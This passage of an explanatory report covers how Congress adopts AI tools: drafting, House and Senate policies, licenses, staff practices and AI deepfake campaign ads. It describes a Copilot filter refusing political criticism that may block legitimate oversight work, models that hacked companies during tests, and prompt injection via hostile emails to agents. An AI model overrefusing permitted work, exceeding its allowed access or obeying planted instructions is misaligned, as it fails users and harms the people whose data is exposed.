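Their case is strongest where a bill depends on choices that nobody has made yet. A better model might cite section 1861(i) correctly every time, but its draft could still be wrong about whether a member wants tribal nations in a program. Schuman's statement is too sweeping as a judgment of what the technology can do. Models are improving quickly, and neither he nor Ballou offered a test of current ones. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed giving the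 same draft bills to trained people and to language models, asking both to find the errors, and comparing the results. Such a test would cost little, and the House attorneys must have thousands of old drafts with known mistakes.

Some drafting is also much simpler than writing a new tax law. A Republican aide told the Post that he uses Copilot to write amendments to appropriations bills. Many such amendments only cut one dollar amount and raise another, or forbid an agency to spend money on a stated purpose. A colleague can check one against the bill in a few minutes. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution in 2023 that carried even less risk, because it only expressed support for Congress's attention to AI and changed no law.

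In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, which it had prepared with an AI tool named the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The plan relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule allows senators to remove provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is only incidental to some other aim. The group said the tool would help it "generate compliant legislative text". The tool can probably find provisions that resemble ones the Senate has removed before. But nobody in the House can know in advance that a text complies, because the Senate judges, on its parliamentarian's advice, whether a budget effect is incidental.

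Two Democrats on the Committee on House Administration also responded to Politico's report. Rep. Joe Morelle of New York said that AI cannot replace the office's "skilled and dedicated professionals". He had been more resigned at the hearing in June, saying he was unsure that using AI to develop legislation quickly was good, "but that's the world we're living in". Rep. Norma Torres of California said that members and their staff are responsible for the legislation they introduce and that this "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". Her principle is sound, but an office that sends in a careless draft does almost none of the extra work it creates, which falls on someone else's staff. The attorneys could change that by returning a draft unread until the aide has checked its citations.

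Hershowitz expects the volume of drafts to become a bigger problem whatever the House does. He told Politico that the problem "was already at 10" and that AI would multiply it by 100. Burke's figures show no increase of that scale so far.

TaxProf Blog is more hopeful and blames the bad drafts on a workflow in which a chatbot is the only step between an idea and a bill. An aide could instead ask a chatbot to do what Hussey did, which was to ask questions about the policy before drafting began. The aide could then bring the answers to the attorneys, who could write the text themselves.

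### State legislatures

State legislators often have far less help, and some already rely on AI for drafting. Amber Hulse, the South Dakota state senator who uses AI for speeches and constituent email, also uses it to write legislation. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, a member of the state's House of Representatives who works full time as a farmland appraiser and increasingly uses AI to manage his legislative work. South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country, with roughly 60 people who help 105 lawmakers with research and drafting. The US House's drafting office alone has more attorneys than that, and each member also has a personal staff.

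Without an AI draft, someone in Roe's position may have no bill at all, or one that a lobbyist wrote, so the case for AI drafting is stronger than it is for members of Congress. The risk is also greater, because fewer people will read the draft before it becomes law, and the Post found that many state legislatures have no rules on AI. According to The New Republic, an Arizona state representative used AI in 2024 to draft a bill on deepfakes (AI-generated media that show real people doing or saying things they never did), and the governor signed it.

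Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, uses chatbots more carefully. She used them to compare how other states protect the personal data they hold, and found a law that interested her. After asking the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about it, she introduced a bill based on California's version. She also uploads draft bills to a chatbot and asks for revisions, but has another person review the result. Starting from a law already in force leaves a model less room to invent things, but it can also make new laws too much like old ones. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sees that danger in AI drafting generally. He doubts the old way was much better, though, since 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and AI "might be an improvement on some of them".

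Priestley told McQue that Vermont's policy staff worry that a lobbyist could use AI to write an amendment and hand it to a committee chair. If the chair accepted it without sending it to the legislature's attorneys, it could pass without any lawyer having read it. She did not know of a case where this had happened.

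## The House's 6,000 Copilot licenses and its rules for AI

The US House has had a written AI policy since 2024, unlike many state legislatures. The public cannot read it because it is on HouseNet, the chamber's internal website. Public information about the policy comes from committee reports, trainers who have read it, and The Washington Post.

### From a private meeting to a House policy

On 19 March 2024 the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the chamber's internal operations, held a private meeting about how much authority the House might give AI. The outside experts included Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency whose AI risk-management framework the committee had told House officials to follow. According to the Post, about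 150 chiefs of staff attended, roughly one for every three House members.

The following month the Committee on House Administration (2024) published five principles, which it calls guardrails. Human oversight means people make any decision with a significant impact and understand the limits and biases of the AI output. Clear policies should cover privacy, data security and ethics, and the House should keep an accurate inventory of its AI tools. The House should test a tool for reliability and bias before staff use it, and continue to monitor it afterwards. Transparency means telling people how the House uses AI and what data it processes. Education means training members and staff.

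The committee kept the guardrails general so that offices could adapt them, which leaves the difficult cases unresolved. On bill drafting, for instance, the committee wrote only that there should be "considerations for disclosing" AI's contribution. In a footnote to the guardrails, the committee disclosed that someone had used an AI tool midway through the drafting to make the text clearer and shorter. House standards for official messages to constituents did not require members to disclose AI-generated information. That March, the commission in charge of those standards agreed to review them.

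In August 2023, the Committee on House Administration asked the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) for a binding AI policy. The result, House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8), is dated 28 August 2024, and the two offices announced it three weeks later in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The policy sets out principles, lists permitted and prohibited uses, and requires staff to protect House data. In its final report that December, the committee promised to review the policy at least once a year because the technology changes quickly.

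In January 2025 the House ordered its officers to keep integrating AI into the chamber's work. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) explains that such an order has the force of a House rule for the length of a Congress. But this order mostly tells officials to promote AI and gives member offices no new duties. Its text, reprinted in Harris's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, says the guardrails will guide members "if they choose to incorporate this technology".

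### How the House approves a chatbot

Any House employee can propose a new use of AI by filling in a form. According to an October report by the Committee on House Administration (2024), the CAO's staff carry out a cybersecurity review, discuss the request with senior colleagues and send the committee a recommendation. The review is supposed to depend on risk, and the House has fast-tracked some uses, such as AI in assistive technology for people with disabilities.

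Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation described a much slower process to House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). She said that all technology submissions go through the same assessment regardless of risk, that it often takes more than a year, and that some submissions never receive a formal answer. Both accounts can be true if the fast track covers new uses of approved software while new products still have to wait. After a year-long review, the version of a chatbot that was assessed may no longer be on sale.

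By April 2026 the CAO had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, according to a POPVOX review of internal policies cited in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). Grok is not on that list, although Rep. Anna Paulina Luna told the Post that a lot of staff use it and that she prefers it.

### The Copilot purchase

In March 2024 Catherine Szpindor, then the House's Chief Administrative Officer, declared Copilot "unauthorized for House use" and had the commercial version removed from the chamber's Windows devices. But her office already planned to evaluate a separate version for governments. On 17 September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that 6,000 House staffers would get Copilot, as reported in FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025). The version the House chose came with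 "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025).

The Post reported that officials chose Copilot because the House already ran on Microsoft software and they thought it safer to keep congressional work inside a single system. Price may also have influenced the choice. AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1, and Johnson's office told Axios that it was discussing that price with Microsoft. Nobody seems to have published what the House paid.

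Technical staff began testing Copilot in June 2025, and offices could sign up from January 2026. Microsoft started delivering training in February. An office that wants Copilot is supposed to have its own written AI policy first, though the Post described this condition as applying "in theory" and found it unclear how many offices have such a policy. The requirement is sensible because it makes a chief of staff think about the risks before anyone uses Copilot, but an office could meet it by copying a template and then ignoring it.

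Six thousand licenses were enough for 65 percent of the 9,247 House staff that Petersen counted in 2023. If member offices had received all the licenses, each would have had nearly 14 for an average staff of 15. Committees and party leaders also needed some.

By August 2026 roughly half the licenses, about 3,000, were in use, or one for every three House employees. The Post did not say whether "in use" means that an aide uses Copilot every day or only that the license has been assigned. *Unleashing Efficiency*, an earlier guide for congressional offices, cites scans of House network traffic suggesting that up to a quarter of staff regularly used some kind of generative AI. That figure covers every chatbot, so Copilot may have brought in some new users or may just have given existing ones an approved tool.

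The other half may have gone unused for several reasons. Some offices may not have written the required policy, some members ban AI altogether, and many aides already had a chatbot they liked. Wilson told Tews in June that she still meets plenty of staffers who have never written a prompt. House officials extended the deal despite the unused licenses.

### A chatbot that won't criticise politicians

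Copilot refuses political requests. A staffer showed the Post a reply in which it declined to write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", including tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans. The Post described the restriction as built into the system but did not report whether Microsoft or the House chose it.

The filter is presumably meant to stop aides from using taxpayer-funded licenses for campaign work, which is forbidden. But blocking criticism is a poor way to prevent campaigning. An aide to a Democratic member is allowed to use office time to write a floor speech blaming the Republican Speaker for blocking a vote, yet going by the wording of that reply, Copilot would refuse to help. The filter would probably allow a speech praising the aide's own boss at a re-election rally, because it criticises nobody, even though House ethics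 rules forbid using official resources to write it.

Oversight work is affected most, because it often consists of criticising officials. Suppose an aide is preparing a hearing with a cabinet secretary who has cancelled a set of energy projects. Copilot might refuse to draft a statement condemning the secretary but still list the main objections to the cancellations. The aide could then add the secretary's name, which is only a small nuisance. If the hearing is about whether the secretary misled Congress, however, the aide can't easily leave the secretary out of the request and may have to write the questions without Copilot's help.

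Nobody has published a test of which requests the filter blocks, and one refused request for attack tweets doesn't show that it blocks much legislative work. The Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot did not complain about the filter to the Post. An aide whose request is refused can switch to Claude or ChatGPT, which the House has also approved and for which the Post reported no similar filter. But the House chose Copilot to keep work in a single system, and each switch moves work out of it.

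### What staff may not do

According to the Post, House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive material, such as constituents' information, into AI tools or to use AI to generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation.

The data rule affects the most people. An aide can ask a chatbot to draft a reply to a veteran whose disability claim is delayed, as long as the prompt doesn't identify the veteran. Deleting the name may not be enough. If the veteran's letter mentions that her late husband was the fire chief of a small town, people from that town could identify her.

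This rule is harder to apply to Copilot, because the version Axios described can connect to a user's email and stored files. If an aide asked it to summarise last week's messages about a post office closure, the program would process the names, addresses and medical problems of everyone who wrote, even though the aide had typed no personal details. No public account of the House rules explains whether that counts as entering constituents' data, or whether Copilot's extra protections make it acceptable.

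Accounts of the deepfake rule differ. According to the Post, it forbids generating deepfakes, while the committee's December 2024 report describes it as forbidding generating deepfake images and using them without the owner's permission. Rep. Jennifer Wexton used a clone of her own voice in the House a month before the policy took effect. The rule would allow this under the committee's wording but might not under the Post's.

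The ban on personnel decisions clearly applies if a chatbot picks the new press secretary. It is less clear whether it applies if a chatbot ranks 200 applications and the chief of staff interviews the top ten, because the chatbot has in effect rejected the other 190. The rule on "finalising" legislation is also unclear. A person must finish the bill, but the published accounts don't say how much that person has to do, so an aide who reads a chatbot's draft once and makes one minor edit could claim to have finished it.

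### The aide who gave Claude his phone

These rules give little help in practice, as one Republican aide's use of Claude shows. The aide, whom the Post interviewed, exported all his phone contacts and text messages, covering years of conversations, into a personal Claude account. He told Claude to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched to them, which pitches they took and which exchanges went badly. The database updates with each new conversation. When his boss wanted to give a television interview about surveillance law, the aide asked Claude whether he had ever pitched a booker on the subject, and it immediately found him a contact.

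The House has conditionally approved Claude Pro, but it is unclear whether the approval covers an account the aide opened himself. The conditions are not public, and the Post did not report which version of Claude he had.

The bigger problem is that he uploaded everything on his phone. The House rules don't specifically protect reporters, and it would be hard to object if he had entered only his notes on published stories. But a congressional aide's phone is likely to hold messages from constituents, colleagues and probably the member, and perhaps things that reporters told him in confidence. He knew that he was "not supposed to put constituent data into AI", as he told the Post. Unless he removed constituents' messages first, he very probably broke that rule, though the Post did not say so.

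POPVOX's template for office policies, *Generative AI Use Policy*, is stricter and easier to apply. It prohibits entering phone numbers, email addresses, private email correspondence or internal strategic discussions. An aide whose office had adopted it would have known the upload was forbidden.

By spring 2026, neither the House nor the Senate had formally approved AI agents for internal use, according to Wilson in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff. An agent is software that can carry out a whole task without a person directing each step. If the aide gets his automatic updates by connecting Claude to his messages and letting it add them to the database, he is probably running an unapproved agent with access to every text he receives. He is using an ordinary chatbot if he pastes in each new conversation himself.

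The same aide uses Claude to run his office's communications budget, the public money that pays for mail and advertisements to constituents. He said he no longer has to touch the data in Excel much. The rules may well allow this, since none of the four prohibitions is about money and a spreadsheet of printing costs contains little sensitive information. He may not enter a mailing list, because it contains constituents' names and addresses.

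Under the guardrail on human oversight, whether he should depends on what "run" means. If Claude adds up invoices and he approves each payment, a person is still making the decisions. If he mostly stops checking, an omitted invoice for a $20,000 mailing could lead the office to spend the same money twice, and he probably wouldn't notice until the bill arrived. The guardrail sets no standard for how closely anyone has to check.

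Zack Florman, the communications director for Rep. Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, also used a personal account. He had no background in coding, but on his own time he used his Gemini subscription to build the Capitol Wire, which monitors two House websites, alerts staff when the floor schedule changes and summarises bills. His case is much easier to defend because all the information he gave the tool was already public. The two cases would probably explain the House's data rule to staff better than another list of principles.

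### Penalties without known cases

A staffer who breaks the AI rules could in theory lose access to the tools, be suspended or fired, or be fined or imprisoned. The prison terms presumably come from other laws, since an internal technology policy cannot create a crime. People familiar with House operations told the Post they knew of no enforcement action by the CAO. A CAO spokesperson said the office could not comment on potential enforcement actions. Some staffers may have been warned quietly without the Post's sources knowing, but penalties that nobody hears about do little to deter others.

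The House has few ways to detect violations of its AI rules. The Post reported that detection largely depends on staffers reporting a colleague or themselves. The CAO once had somewhat better information because it paid for ChatGPT Plus during the first trial and required users to report how they used it. In February 2024 it stopped paying, so offices bought their own subscriptions and the reporting requirement ended. The CAO hoped this would increase use. Scans of network traffic can still show visits to chatbot sites, but they would miss an aide who uploads his messages from a personal phone at home.

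Enforcement is also awkward because aides work for members, not for the CAO. The CAO can cut off an account fairly easily, but the member would normally decide whether to dismiss the aide with the database, and that member benefited from the database by getting a television booking.

Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules. The aide with the database said there were "weird things around where the rules are" and that he did not know all of them. Wilson told appropriators that she heard much the same in every training session she gave. Offices that ask for training are likely to be unsure of themselves, so her sample is not random, but it is larger than the Post's and includes people who were not talking to a reporter.

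Along with HITPOL 8, the CAO's staff posted a plain-language explanation, answers to common questions and a list of vetted uses on HouseNet, but the House has lacked someone to teach the rules. The CAO created an AI Center of Excellence in April 2024 without dedicated staff or funding, and Wilson testified two years later that it had operated that way since. She told Tews that the technology offices also avoid telling members exactly how to use the tools, because they want each member to decide how much to use them.

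That deference makes more sense for matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot may draft a newsletter, than for constituents' private information. A woman who writes to her representative about her immigration case cannot choose which office handles it, so her privacy should not depend on how enthusiastic that office is about AI.

Wilson asked appropriators for $1 million to set up an independent office that would train members and their aides. It would start with six staff, too few to visit every office often, but the AI Center of Excellence had none. Her organisation has campaigned for this idea and already does some of the training with philanthropic money. She also asked for $500,000 so that the CAO could hire more reviewers and sort submissions by risk.

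### Keeping pace with the executive branch

People familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress has moved quickly partly because the government it oversees is doing the same. The Trump administration has pushed AI into agencies since early 2025. One of those people said that if the House fails to keep pace with the executive branch, "then we're not performing effective oversight". The committee made a similar argument in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. It wrote that Congress's technology had always lagged behind, and that AI could make its small staff more equal to the "vast executive branch agencies" it oversees.

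Wilson reported that Defense Department personnel built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks this spring, for tasks such as drafting reports and processing financial data. A committee aide who has never used an agent will struggle to ask the Pentagon good questions about them. If an agency uses AI to produce thousands of pages in response to a request from Congress, aides will need AI to find the relevant ones.

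This is a good argument for buying tools and training people to use them, but it does not justify weak enforcement, because checking where constituents' data goes would not slow an investigation of the Pentagon. It also supports the critics on one point, since executive agencies publish many of their rules on AI, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* points out, while Congress keeps its policies internal. Wilson told FedScoop that neither chamber has a public list of approved tools or of the requirements for approval, which makes it difficult to hold the chambers accountable or compare them with the agencies.

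She has asked appropriators to direct the CAO to publish its technology requirements and explain how companies can submit products. In early 2025, Marci Harris, who heads the POPVOX Foundation, called for the House to revise HITPOL 8 itself, partly to encourage responsible innovation.

The House could keep its security reviews private and publish the rest of HITPOL 8, so that constituents could see what an aide may do with their letters. A detailed list of approved software could help an attacker choose a target, but newspapers have already named the main chatbots, and a rule against pasting in a constituent's medical history would not help an attacker. Some parts of Congress have been more open. In 2024 the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the Clerk of the House all published inventories of how they used AI, while the CAO marked its own "For internal use only".

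## Which AI tools the Senate allows

The House and Senate each choose their own software, so a chatbot allowed in one chamber may not be allowed in the other. In the Senate, this is up to the Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief law enforcement officer, whose office also runs its technology. The current Sergeant at Arms, Jennifer Hemingway, told appropriators in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026) that her office had issued an AI policy in October 2025 and had also set up an AI Governance Board to oversee new tools and manage their risks.

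The Senate's policy is internal, like the House's, but Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation made its main feature public by describing it to FedScoop. The policy sorts tools by the data they may handle. Tier 1 tools are for non-sensitive Senate data, and Tier 2 tools are for official Senate data.

Neither "non-sensitive" nor "official data" has a public definition. A speech already printed in the Congressional Record is presumably non-sensitive, and a private memo advising a senator how to vote is presumably official data. A constituent's letter about her immigration case is harder to classify. It might count as official data, or the policy might bar it from chatbots altogether, as the House rules and Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office policy bar constituents' personal information.

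Because the Senate sorts tools by data, an aide who knows a tool's tier and what kind of document she has can usually decide for herself whether to use it. That is easier than working out when a bill counts as "finalised" under the House rules. But the tiers don't determine whether a chatbot may rank job applicants or write a floor speech. The Senate policy may cover such uses elsewhere, and offices can add their own rules.

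### What the March memo allows

In March 2026 the Sergeant at Arms's chief information officer approved Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for use with Senate data. According to Wilson, they were the first Tier 2 tools. The New York Times reported the decision on 10 March, and 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* gives the full text of the announcement. All Senate employees could use Copilot Chat immediately, and each could also have one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise.

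FedScoop reported that the Senate had allowed ChatGPT and the chatbots Google and Microsoft then offered since 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Under those terms, an aide could ask ChatGPT how crop insurance works, but she probably could not paste in her senator's unpublished amendment to a farm bill and ask for the likely objections. Now she presumably can, which matters because much of an aide's daily work involves material that is not yet public.

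The memo gives the most detail about Copilot, which it suggests using to draft and edit documents, summarise information, prepare talking points and do research. Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless a user shares it in a prompt, and it does not search drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. Anything a user shares stays in Microsoft's government cloud, under the same controls as other Senate data.

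An aide who wants a summary of last week's mail about a post office closure must therefore paste in the messages. This is slower than the House version that Axios described, which can connect to a user's email and files, but the aide knows what she has shared. A vague question is also less likely to bring up a colleague's confidential memo from a shared folder. The design does not prevent aides from pasting in too much. It is unclear whether a Word document counts as shared when Copilot is open in the sidebar.

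The memo contains no such assurances about Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise. The Senate may have obtained similar terms from Google and OpenAI, but neither company answered FedScoop's questions about the agreements, and Microsoft declined to comment.

RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff* (2026), a report on a conservative news site, says the memo warns offices not to enter classified or sensitive information. The memo's published text has no such warning, but it refers staff to the Senate AI policy, which may well include one. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that committee aides who work with classified information follow separate, strict protocols. How those protocols apply to chatbots is not public, and a spokesperson for the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee declined to discuss it, citing security.

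### Why Claude was missing

The list the Senate circulated left out Claude, which House staff were already allowed to use. The omission was inconvenient for senators too, since Claude was the most commonly used chatbot among the Democrats NOTUS interviewed.

The memo does not mention Claude or explain why it was left out. Six weeks after the news of the memo, Hemingway testified that more than 40 reviews of additional AI tools were in progress. She did not list the tools, but Claude may have been left out simply because its review was not finished. The two-tier framework was only five months old in March, and Wilson has said that House reviews often take more than a year.

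RedState pointed to Anthropic's lawsuit against the federal government as another possible reason. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had sought assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

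A connection is possible, but it is only inferred from the timing. An official choosing chatbots that month might well have preferred to avoid a company that the Pentagon had just called a risk. However, the Pentagon does not decide what software Congress may use, and RedState itself noted that the memo does not mention the lawsuit or the designation.

The House faced the same dispute and still had Claude on its approved list in April and August, which is weak evidence against a political explanation. However, keeping an approved tool takes less courage than approving a new one during a lawsuit, so the Senate may have been more cautious for political reasons.

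In June, Wilson told Tews that the Senate still had not approved Claude, and that staff from different offices may not have access to the same tools. A mid-August Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, listed Claude as cleared only in the House. The Senate does not publish a list of approved tools, so it could have approved Claude since then without telling the public.

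This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether senators who use Claude are following the rules. Sen. Angus King used it on a phone during a hearing to look up wind and solar capacity, a question that posed little risk to Senate data. Whether he broke a rule depends on whether Claude had Tier 1 approval and whether the policy covers that phone, and neither is public.

### Agents and other advanced tools

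On 23 September 2026, McDaniel reported for NPR that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, which is partly about agents.

Hemingway had told appropriators in April that her office would review agents in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, a week after McDaniel's report. She gave booking plane tickets as an example of what agents can do, and did not describe them as banned.

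The security case for waiting is strong. To book a flight, an agent needs the senator's calendar, a means of payment and permission to act in other programs, whereas Copilot Chat works only with what the aide gives it. An aide can throw away a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have bought the wrong ticket or sent the senator's itinerary to a stranger before she notices the mistake. Senate offices also have to read mail from anyone who writes. A hostile email could contain instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to forward other messages, and language models sometimes treat such text as a request from their user.

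Hemingway testified that attackers had successfully targeted some legislative branch organisations over the past year. AI systems can also cause damage that nobody intended. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The test environment had remained connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Booking a flight is a much less risky task, but a Senate office could also be wrong about what its agent can access.

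The same incident is a reason for lawmakers to learn about these systems. In July, members of both chambers introduced bills that would require companies to test models before deploying them. A senator whose staff have only used chatbots may think of AI as a program that sometimes gives wrong answers, and write a law to address that problem. Someone who has watched an agent work for an hour is more likely to ask which accounts it can open, how to stop it and who pays for the damage. Sen. Bernie Sanders made a similar argument when he defended his conversation with Claude.

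Staff could learn about agents without connecting them to Senate email, though. The Sergeant at Arms could set up a few computers with no link to the Senate network, fill them with public documents and letters from invented constituents, and let staff try the newest agents there. Staff would learn most of what they need for writing laws, and an agent that forwarded the wrong letter would harm nobody.

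Hemingway's office also plans to evaluate AI features that companies have added to software the Senate already supports. These features may be harder to control than a new chatbot because they can arrive in a routine update without any office asking for them.

### What the licenses cost

Hemingway asked for $2.8 million to pay for AI licenses beyond fiscal 2026. This is less than 1 percent of her office's $400.6 million request, but about an eighth of the increase she wanted over the previous year. It is also nearly 18 times what House offices spent on named AI tools in the 15 months to March 2026, though the two sums are not directly comparable because the House figure leaves out Copilot and the Senate money would pay for licenses across the whole chamber.

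Hemingway argued that central funding frees offices to spend their own money on other things. It also removes one reason for aides to use free personal accounts, which may have weaker protections. In her testimony, she did not give a price per license or say how the money is divided between Google and OpenAI. FedScoop could not determine whether the Senate got the $1 price that AI companies have offered executive agencies. If it did, the $2.8 million may be what the licenses cost once that introductory price ends.

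The Senate's published spending records do little to show which AI tools it allows. POPVOX found no AI tools in them, and the only supplier of legislative information it could identify in 18 months of records was BGOV, with two entries totaling $13,176. In the House records, it found about $6.2 million for a broader group of suppliers that included BGOV and Microsoft. The Senate almost certainly spends far more than $13,176 on such services, so the search must have missed most of its purchases, which could easily include AI tools.

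People inside the Senate have access to more guidance. More than 300 staff from 78 Senate offices belong to an AI working group, and the Senate's training office offers a self-paced course. But Wilson told Tews that the House and Senate technology offices had provided little training on the tools they approved. She and Hemingway may both be right, because voluntary groups and courses tend to attract people who are already interested.

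A constituent has no comparable way to look up whether her senator's aides may paste her letter into ChatGPT, or how long OpenAI would keep it. Publishing the March memo did no obvious harm. The public learned what Copilot can access, which the Senate could have announced itself.

### Buying from the companies Congress regulates

Free licenses encourage Senate aides to rely on Microsoft, Google and OpenAI while their senators decide what rules those companies must follow. The Post, which raised this conflict of interest, reported no case of a company exploiting it.

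The most direct danger is a slanted answer. Suppose an aide asks ChatGPT for the best arguments for and against a bill that would make OpenAI test its models before release. The answer might favour the company because someone there had instructed the chatbot to do so, or because the industry's arguments were more common in the training data. The aide could not tell which was the cause, and might not notice the slant at all. Asking Gemini the same question could reveal a bias specific to OpenAI, but a testing law would probably apply to Google too, and both chatbots might have the same bias. The aide could also ask the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts have no stake in either company.

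The persuasion experiments are somewhat reassuring, since Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect on opinions unless the chatbot was instructed to argue one side. A company would therefore probably have to slant its chatbot deliberately to influence opinions much, and it would risk a scandal if an employee revealed this.

Dependence on one chatbot could be a problem even if all its answers were fair. Once an office has built its routines around the product, the maker can raise the price, and a senator may hesitate over a law that could take it away. To address this, Wilson (2026) proposed a fund in her testimony to House appropriators. It would give legislative support offices temporary funding to compare at least two AI platforms before committing to one, including $250,000 for the Congressional Budget Office and $100,000 for the Congressional Research Service. She wanted subject experts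 to lead the tests rather than technical staff, because subject experts can best judge the answers.

The Senate's three approved chatbots offer some of the same protection. But each employee gets a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, but not both, so few are likely to compare the two unless their office arranges it.

Defenders of the purchases can reply that Congress has always bought from companies it regulates. This fairly answers the worry about prices, because Congress can negotiate or change suppliers, but it does not address the worry that the chatbots' answers could be slanted.

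Governments can also use their buying power against a company, as critics of the Pentagon say it did with Anthropic. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, though a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning would apply to every chatbot on the Senate's list, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can influence their models too.

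The Senate could reduce its dependence by running a language model on its own computers. Hemingway plans to evaluate such models, which would let offices use AI without the cloud, and she asked for a data scientist to lead the work. The company that trained the model would not be able to see the prompts or change the model without the Senate's knowledge. But the Senate would almost certainly start with a model trained elsewhere, and any slant from that training would remain. One data scientist is unlikely to build a rival to ChatGPT, but could regularly test the approved chatbots on questions about the companies that make them.

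## Republican AI-generated videos in the 2026 congressional campaigns

The House's ban on making deepfakes with official resources does not apply to the party campaign committees, which are bound only by election law. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, has used AI video aggressively since October 2025.

### Three NRSC videos

During the government shutdown that month, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us", meaning that his party was winning politically. Weigel (2026) reported in *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* that he had not said it on camera, so the NRSC used AI to make a video of him saying it with an invented smirk. In print the line sounds like a party leader discussing tactics with a political reporter, while in the video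 he seems to be enjoying the shutdown.

The NRSC invented more in its video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An AI-generated Talarico smiles in front of a Texas flag and recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years ago. "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country," he says. A voice whispers "white men", and he adds, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear on the screen, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). PolitiFact (2026) confirmed that Talarico wrote the posts but that the footage is fake.

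"So true" appears to be the NRSC's own addition, since it is a comment on the posts and not part of them. The label applies to the whole video, so it doesn't show which words are Talarico's. A viewer who notices it could wrongly conclude that he never wrote the posts, or could conclude that only the pictures are artificial and he did say "So true".

The third video shows Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate in North Carolina, posing outside a women's bathroom with a bearded, purple-haired man. It is not based on anything Cooper said or did. The disclaimer reads, "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands." ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI-generated content.) This discloses the use of AI, but as part of the joke.

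Candidates and outside groups made videos that put real remarks in invented settings, as well as videos that were entirely invented. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad in which Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis and says that "God was nonbinary". Talarico made the remarks in other settings, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). A notice about AI appeared at the bottom of the screen only after 20 seconds. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, invented everything in its video of Talarico singing a parody song in a dress. The group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

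Some AI-generated campaign ads show invented scenes that viewers could easily believe. In one, Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, appeared to laugh at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A group in Oklahoma spent more than $200,000 to air an ad that showed the Democrat running for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and did not disclose the use of AI. Viewers had little reason to doubt the image, since a photograph of two Democrats at a party event would not be unusual. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) describes both ads in its summary of a New York Times investigation.

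Republicans also used AI against each other. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January, Sen. John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video depicting Rep. Wesley Hunt, a rival for the Republican nomination, as a "show dog", again without a disclosure. That omission probably misled very few people.

### How many AI ads ran, and who paid for them

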